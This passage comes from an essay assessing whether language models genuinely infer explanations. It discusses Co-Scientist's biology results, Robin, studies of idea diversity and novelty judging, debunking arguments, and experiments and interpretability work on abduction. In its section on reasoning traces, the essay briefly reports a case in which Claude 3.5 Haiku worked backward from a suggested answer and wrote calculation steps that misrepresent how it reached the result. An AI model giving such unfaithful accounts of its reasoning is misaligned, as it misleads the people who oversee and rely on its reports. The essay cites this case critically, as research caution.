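The team also tested seven drug combinations. In one leukemia cell line, the drugs mostly reinforced each other. In another, the drugs in some combinations reinforced each other, while those in others worked against each other.

For liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver, experts selected three top-ranked hypotheses about which regulators of gene activity to target. Drugs against two of the three reduced scarring in small, laboratory-grown liver-like tissues without poisoning the cells. The researchers had already narrowed the task considerably. Gary Peltz, who worked on the study at Stanford, told PsyPost that the team used a single, carefully prepared prompt specifying the type of mechanism and the experimental method.

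Four of eight individual leukemia drugs and two of three fibrosis targets showed some effect. The paper reports the failures in its results, but the caption to its first figure wrongly describes all the hypotheses as verified. These rates are hard to interpret because experts chose what to test and there was no comparison group. If the same specialists had picked eight drugs without Co-Scientist, some of those would probably have inhibited leukemia cells too.

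Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes most of these hypotheses as straightforward claims that a given drug will work for a given disease. They require some reasoning about mechanisms but are closer to proposals than explanations. Co-Scientist's third test was a much better test of abduction.

### How did the same DNA get into different species?

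Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a capsid, which is a protein shell containing its DNA, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Some stretches of bacterial DNA, known as cf-PICIs, can also travel between bacteria. They make their own capsids but rely on phages for tails. They matter to medicine because they can carry genes for antibiotic resistance.

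Researchers led by José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London had found nearly identical cf-PICIs in different bacteria, including one in seven species from five genera. This was surprising because a phage tail usually recognizes only one species, or even one strain.

*Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He, Patkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the laboratory's answer. Infected bacteria release cf-PICI capsids that contain DNA but have no tails. The capsids then attach to tails from phages that infect other species, and the tail determines which bacteria receive the DNA. To test this, the researchers mixed tailless capsids from *Klebsiella pneumoniae* with tails from *E. coli* phages and measured whether the DNA could enter various species.

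Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that, before publishing the answer, they asked Co-Scientist how cf-PICIs could spread across bacterial species. According to the *Nature* paper, the system had minimal background information. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs use the tails of diverse phages to widen their range of hosts, which matched the laboratory's finding. In Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), Costa calls the hypothesis "a mirror of the experimental results".

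This is impressive because the system could not have copied the finding from a published paper, and because it both generated the correct hypothesis and ranked it first, so no expert had to pick it out of a long list.

However, the introduction and references of He, Patkowski and colleagues show that most of the relevant findings had already been published. The laboratory had previously found cf-PICIs in many host species and shown that they make capsids and package their DNA without help, and then need only phage tails to move. Other biologists had established that the tail largely determines which bacteria a phage can infect, that capsids and tails form separately, and that phages seem to make more tails than they need.

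The remaining step is fairly short. If a cf-PICI needs only a tail, and the tail determines the host, then tails from different phages could take it to different hosts. Co-Scientist may have found the earlier work through its web search or been given it directly. A commenter in the forum thread *sparks of original thought*, citing *New Scientist*, says the team had published something related and fed it to the system, but this account is second-hand. Either way, the test shows that Co-Scientist could combine published facts into a correct explanation that was not yet public. People disagree about whether that counts as inference or recombination.

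The system also got some help from the question. Penadés and Costa's team had already identified the fact that needed explaining, and because they knew the answer when they wrote the question, they may have unintentionally hinted at it in the wording. They are also coauthors of the *Nature* paper, and Imperial College London says the researchers are now working with Google to develop the system further.

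The laboratory spent much of its several years on experiments, so comparing that time with Co-Scientist's two days would be misleading. The laboratory's paper describes the idea that capsids might join the tails of other phages as the hypothesis that prompted the investigation, so the researchers had it before they confirmed it. Co-Scientist proposed the same hypothesis but did not test it.

Penadés said that Co-Scientist's other four leading hypotheses also made sense, and that his team was now working on one it had never thought of. Confirming that hypothesis would provide stronger evidence than the original match, because nobody would have known the answer when the system proposed it. Until then, its plausibility is weak evidence, since reviewers' first impressions proved so unreliable in the Stanford study. One question is also too few to establish a success rate for Co-Scientist.

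### Robin and the interpretation of results

*Nature* published a paper on a second system, Robin, on the same day as the Co-Scientist paper. Robin comes from the nonprofit research organization FutureHouse. Clinical Laboratory International reports that two of Robin's agents search the literature and a third, Finch, analyzes laboratory data and proposes follow-up experiments.

Finch's role is relevant to abduction because the system has to interpret new observations and can then revise its hypotheses. The language models in the AthenaBench test rarely changed their first answer as evidence arrived, so a system that revised its explanations well in response to laboratory data would be doing better than most of them did.

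FutureHouse's main example of Robin's work was a search for a drug to treat macular degeneration, an eye disease. Like Co-Scientist's leukemia candidates, a candidate drug for this disease is mainly a proposal about what will work. One promising drug can't establish how reliable Robin is. That would require counting all the proposals people tested, including the failures, and recording who chose them.

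### Narrow ideas and generous judges

A system that generates thousands of hypotheses may still explore only a small range. In their first study, Si and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 ideas on each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. Newer models have a related problem. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compared the ideas in 11,683 published papers with ideas from nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each paper, the researchers identified four to eight earlier studies that had probably inspired it, then gave the models the titles and abstracts of those studies and asked for a new idea.

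A need to connect separate lines of work was the main motivation for 12.1% of the human ideas and 47.1% to 64.2% of the ideas from each model. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of model ideas. The goal of the human papers was more often to explain something, measure something or examine a risk.

The task probably caused part of this difference. The models were told to look for gaps across the supplied papers, which encourages answers that connect them. The human authors had no such instructions, and their ideas had also survived experiments and peer review. A fairer test would give the models one puzzling result and ask what might explain it. Still, the tendency appeared in every model. If it also appeared in that fairer test, it would be a serious limitation for abduction, because the best explanation is sometimes a new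 entity or mechanism that no combination of existing papers contains.

LLMs can also disagree with experts about novelty. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, reconstructed the research questions behind published computer science papers and had models write five questions from the same background literature. On 50 examples, two human experts and two LLM judges compared how non-obvious the published paper's question was with the best of five from GPT-5.5. The experts preferred the published paper's question 78% and 56% of the time. The LLM judges preferred it only 8% and 18% of the time, and preferred GPT-5.5's question 82% and 52% of the time.

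The LLM judges' preference is less striking because the model had five attempts and the authors had one. If all six questions were equally good and there were no ties, the best of the model's five would win 83% of the time (five in six). The experts' disagreement with the LLM judges is better evidence that LLM judges overrate model-written questions. There were only two experts, and they agreed with each other on 60% of the examples, but both preferred the authors' question even to the model's best.

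The experts found many of the model's questions narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. They thought the questions imitated the form of a research gap without being especially original, and the LLM judges may have rewarded that form.

This is a problem for systems like Co-Scientist, whose tournament relies on a language model to assess novelty. Searching the literature partly helps. When Gottweis and colleagues gave the reviewing agent published ideas, it rated their novelty 6.14 out of 10 without a search tool and 2.38 with one. But a search cannot show whether an unpublished idea is a trivial variation on existing work, which is the kind of judgment on which the experts and the LLM judges disagreed.

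## Explanatory inference or pattern matching?

More correct answers like Co-Scientist's won't show whether models infer explanations or recombine what others have written. Philosophers have argued about what language models could be doing in principle, and a few experiments have tried to distinguish inference from imitation.

### The argument that models only imitate abduction

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that language models have "a stochastic core and an abductive appearance". (A stochastic process is one that involves chance.) Their argument runs roughly as follows:

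1. A model produces text by repeatedly picking the next token, a word or part of a word, using probabilities it learned in training.
2. Nothing in this process checks an explanation against the world.
3. The explanations look good because the training text is full of explanations that people had reasoned their way to.
4. So models show the appearance of abduction without performing it.

In an invented exchange that Floridi and colleagues use as their main example, someone asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model answers that cold weakens batteries and thickens engine oil, and adds that, "based on your description", the battery is the most likely cause. A mechanic might say the same, but Floridi and colleagues think the model is only stringing together probable sentences about car trouble, and that it learned the closing verdict as a typical conversational move. The example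 illustrates the worry well, since the model cites the user's description as evidence when the user had described nothing except the cold.

Floridi and colleagues also criticize models for "over-abduction", which means offering an explanation when none is justified. A person might ask for more information where a model guesses. This is a real fault, but people also explain too much, and nobody concludes that they cannot do abduction. Floridi and colleagues recommend giving models the ability to say "I do not know", so they seem to think the fault can be fixed.

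The description of token sampling is accurate, but it covers only how each token is selected. Before each selection, the network performs a long calculation that sets the probabilities, and any reasoning would take place in that calculation. Chance enters only when the system picks a token. A user can remove it by always taking the most probable token, but this would hardly change whether the model is reasoning or imitating.

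Working with probabilities doesn't rule out abduction either. Floridi and colleagues accept that a Bayesian network that calculates the most probable disease from a patient's symptoms is "effectively performing" inference to the best explanation. Such a network doesn't understand illness any more than a language model does. A better reason for treating the two differently is that the network's probabilities are about diseases, while the language model's are about words. A language model might favor "battery" because a weak battery is the most likely cause, or because the word often appears near "cold morning". Both reasons lead to the same answer in ordinary cases, so researchers can only tell which one applies by testing unusual cases.

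The lack of checking is a weaker objection to systems that search the literature or receive laboratory results. Floridi and colleagues reply that such additions support their point, since a model that needs an "abduction engine" must lack one, just as a model that needs a calculator is unreliable at arithmetic. That is fair as a claim about the model alone, but checking is not part of abduction as Peirce described it. Adams and Leverrier inferred an eighth planet before astronomers found it, and their inference would have been abductive even if no one had looked. Floridi and colleagues also describe a two-stage model of science in which abduction proposes an explanation and induction assesses it, and they write that models seem to perform only the first stage, which on that account is abduction.

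Models learn from human explanations, as medical students do. The important question is whether a model has learned to explain new cases or only to repeat familiar explanations. Floridi and colleagues suggest that models fail when a puzzle has an unfamiliar twist, which is a testable claim. They are less convincing when they attribute models' successes to patterns in the training data and treat failures as evidence that reasoning is absent, because then no test score could count against their conclusion.

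In their conclusion they go further and write that a language model "proves nothing", which is no longer tenable. As Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This refutes the remark, but because a proof is deductive, it doesn't settle whether models can do abduction.

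### The case against debunking

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend a view much closer to the opposite one. The group, which includes two Google researchers, asks more broadly when it is reasonable to say that a model knows, believes or reasons. They think we should describe a system that converses coherently in these terms by default, until someone gives a good reason not to.

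"It is just predicting the next token" is a good reason to deny that a model is reasoning only if prediction and reasoning are competing explanations of its output and prediction is the better one. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that the two usually compete. A neuroscientist can explain someone's behavior by the firing of neurons without showing that the person wasn't thinking. Likewise, predicting the next word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can itself be a logical task. A model trained on prediction could learn to reason, although the training doesn't guarantee it.

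They also doubt that the token explanation is better. It is simpler because it doesn't add any mental capacities, but simplicity is a reason to prefer one explanation only when the two are otherwise equal. "Next-token prediction" fits any output after the fact and doesn't help us predict what a model will get right. If we say that a model has a certain ability, we can at least predict that it will succeed at other tasks requiring the same ability.

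Grzankowski and colleagues warn against concluding too quickly from such failures that models lack the ability. Models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" because they receive words as tokens rather than as separate letters, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also make systematic mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that the question should say Noah.

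This is a strong reply to arguments that dismiss reasoning merely by describing how models work, but it is weaker as evidence that models do reason. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that training on people's reports of conscious experience could fully explain why models produce such reports. A skeptic could likewise say that training on people's explanations fully explains why models produce explanations. The best answer is that a model can copy a report of pain whether or not it feels any, whereas a correct explanation of a new case has to fit facts that no earlier text put together. The dispute therefore depends on whether models can correctly explain cases when they could not have copied the explanation.

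Excusing failures can also go too far. A model that can do abduction should be able to identify several altered rules at once, but in the test by Steiglechner and colleagues, models often found only some of them. Attributing every such result to factors unrelated to abduction is the same mistake as attributing every success to the training data.

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes and criticizes Cappelen and Dever's "Whole Hog Thesis", according to which ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent "on par with humans". Pietsch (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Sun*, argues that next-word prediction is real inference but inductive, since models generalize from an enormous number of examples without starting from hypotheses about language. This is a plausible account of how models learn, but it leaves open what a trained model does with a puzzling observation, because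 a system could learn abduction by induction.

### Three senses of "genuine"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "genuine", which can mean at least three things:

- **Reliability:** the model gives good explanations in new cases as well as familiar ones.
- **Sensitivity:** its answers depend on what makes an explanation good, so they change when the relevant evidence changes and not when only the wording does.
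- **Process:** the right kind of internal process produces the answer, such as representing several hypotheses and comparing how well they explain the evidence.

Floridi and colleagues mainly deny that models have the right process, whereas most benchmarks measure reliability, so a high score is only indirect evidence against their claim. Reliability and the right process can occur separately. An experienced doctor may reliably recognize a disease at a glance without comparing it with alternatives, while a student may compare the possibilities carefully and still be wrong for lack of knowledge.

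### Answering without the question

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested how sensitive four language models are to the question in multiple-choice tests by showing them only the answer choices. They used three tests: ARC (school science), MMLU (academic subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues). Without the question, a model that relies on it should do no better than the majority baseline, which always picks the letter that is most often correct. The models beat this baseline in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and test. The highest score was 58.5%, by LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, 33 percentage points above the baseline.

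The answer choices may contain artifacts. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed which were correct. BERT may have used similar cues when it beat chance on ART given only the explanations.

The other reading is that the models inferred the missing question from the choices. This would be abduction, with the choices as the observation and the question as the hypothesis that explains why they appear together. To test this, Balepur and colleagues had the models write a question from the choices and then answer it. Accuracy was about the same as before on ARC and MMLU. In 50 cases where LLaMA-2 picked the correct ARC answer this way, 43 of the questions it wrote were answerable, and 18 of those 43 (42%) meant the same as the original.

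LLaMA-2 recovered the real question in about a third of the 50 successes, which is impressive but leaves most of them unexplained. The researchers also tested for memorization by replacing all four choices with copies of the correct one, or with blanks, so that only a model that had memorized the letter could succeed. The models rarely beat the baseline. Memorized letters are therefore an unlikely explanation, but a model could still have memorized which answers go with which questions.

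These were small or early models. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) reports the same test on 12 newer models, all of which scored well above chance from the choices alone. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning before answering improved accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and test when the question was hidden, compared with 25 when it was visible. On ARC and MMLU, the models did much better with the question than without it, so they were not relying only on the choices.

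The researchers also read 180 of the models' written reasoning traces on ARC. In some, the models used shallow cues. One question was which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat), and the choices were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only object not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model incorrectly chose the bottle.

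Other traces recalled facts, eliminated false statements or guessed the question. When models guessed a question and chose the right answer, their guess matched the original question 83% of the time on ARC, compared with 9% when they chose a wrong answer. This suggests that inferring the question helped, although ARC has been public since 2018 and the models may have seen the questions before. Newly written questions would be a better test.

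The traces are weaker evidence of how the models reached their answers. They passed several checks, such as mentioning cues that the researchers had planted among the choices, but Salimi and colleagues treat written reasoning in AbductionBench as an output, not a faithful record of a model's internal computation. This caution is sensible because, in one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a suggested answer to a calculation it could not do and worked backward from that answer to produce the steps it wrote.

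### Identifying a chatbot from its replies

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) designed an experiment that makes copying much harder. They further trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training included 300 questions and answers about each chatbot but no examples of its replies.

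The researchers then showed each model a conversation in which its own earlier replies followed one chatbot's habits, and asked it to give its name and describe its behavior. Nothing in the conversation described the chatbots. To answer "Pangolin", the model had to connect its German replies with the fact, learned in training, that Pangolin replies in German.

GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time before seeing any German replies, and at least 84% of the time after seeing one or more. It did not identify the other two chatbots, and replies full of vowels actually made it less likely to answer "Axolotl". GPT-4o mini did not identify any of the three.

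In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models over seven rounds on replies with more and more words beginning with vowels. The GPT-4o trained on the descriptions reached an average of 50% such words after four rounds, while an ordinary GPT-4o needed all seven. The descriptions apparently made Axolotl's habit easier to learn. The model also called itself Axolotl more often at first, but from the sixth round it did so less often than before this training. The later training may have erased some of what it had learned about the chatbots.

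This experiment tests reliability in a new case, and the Pangolin result is good evidence that a model can sometimes get from examples to an explanation without a text to imitate. But only one of the three chatbots succeeded, which is far from reliable, and GPT-4o was well behind the best models by late 2026.

It is also unclear how the model identifies the chatbot. Imran and colleagues suggest that it may first infer the behavior ("these replies are in German") and then recall which chatbot behaves that way. Alternatively, training may have stored the name and description so close together in the network that German text activates both. They suggest that only the two-step process would let a model answer other questions, such as which chatbot would not have written the replies, or whether the chatbot is named after an amphibian. Those questions would make a good follow-up test.

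### Confusing what follows with what explains

*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) compared abduction and deduction using the same materials. A typical abductive item gives two premises, that everything that was in the bag is white and that these balls are white. The hypothesis that the balls were in the bag would explain their color. The deductive version swaps the hypothesis with the second premise, so the balls are given as having been in the bag, and it follows that they are white. Each version had 216 items, and the answer options were a statement, its negation and "neither".

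Without solved examples, GPT-4 scored 41.7% on abduction and 72.2% on deduction. With eight, its deduction score rose to 95.8%, but its abduction score fell to 28.7%. Llama-3-70B had the best abduction score with eight examples, 75.5%, and scored 84.7% on deduction. The abduction and deduction tasks use matching materials, so these scores are better evidence than comparisons between unrelated benchmarks that abduction was harder for these models. However, the models are old and could write only a few words, which left no room to reason. GPT-5.4's near-perfect score on AbductionRules suggests that newer models may do much better.

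GPT-4's errors are more informative than its total score. "Neither" was the correct answer in 108 abduction items, half of the total, so always choosing it would have scored 50%. Without examples, GPT-4 never chose it in those items. In each of them, one of the other options follows logically from the premises but doesn't explain the observation. For example, if everything waterproof is sold at a certain shop and these shoes are waterproof, it follows that the shop sells them, but this doesn't explain why they are waterproof. Figures in the paper imply that GPT-4 chose the option that followed in 103 of the 108 items. It mostly confused what follows from an observation with what would explain it, which is a failure of sensitivity rather than over-abduction.

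Scores also depended on whether the rule was believable. Without examples, GPT-4 got 47.0% of the abduction items right when the rule agreed with common beliefs and 34.8% when it contradicted them (for example, "everything made in the sweet restaurant is spicy"). The gap is only eight items out of 66. Abe and colleagues call the bias human-like because psychologists have found it in people's deductive reasoning, but they did not test people on these items. The bias is a fault here because the task stipulates the rule, but in everyday abduction a reasoner should give more weight to explanations that fit what is already known.

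### Looking inside the model

Evidence about how models reach their answers has to come partly from interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside a network. In their survey, Salimi and colleagues describe the internal mechanisms of abduction as largely unexplored and conclude that researchers cannot yet fully verify whether models perform genuine abductive inference or mainly match surface patterns.

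There are a few suggestive cases. In one, researchers described to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. It answered "visual disturbances", a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but the researchers found activity inside the network that represented it, along with weaker candidates such as gallbladder disease. When they suppressed the preeclampsia activity, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits gallbladder and bile disorders.

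This is fairly good evidence that the model used an unstated hypothesis to choose its answer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it only produces probable sentences. However, the example was a textbook case, and the method reveals only part of what the network does. Strong associations between symptoms and diseases could produce the same activity without any comparison of how well each disease explains the symptoms. In a similar case involving possible heart failure, the researchers could not tell whether the model was comparing the possible diagnoses.

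Research on the same model is also relevant to the charge of over-abduction. When researchers asked which sport an unknown person named Michael Batkin plays, the model declined to answer. They found that it declined by default, and that recognizing a familiar name turned this default off. When they artificially triggered that recognition for Batkin's name, the model named a sport, apparently at random. The model therefore had some internal signal of whether it knew the answer, contrary to Floridi and colleagues' claim that models have no awareness of their own ignorance. But the signal concerned names, and a model may be much worse at detecting when it lacks the evidence for an explanation.

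A more decisive experiment would use a case in which the more familiar explanation is the worse one, such as the story of Carl and the tortillas. Researchers could look for internal activity representing the rude cashier and the missing tortillas, then change what Carl went to buy and see whether the relative strength of the two representations changes as it should.
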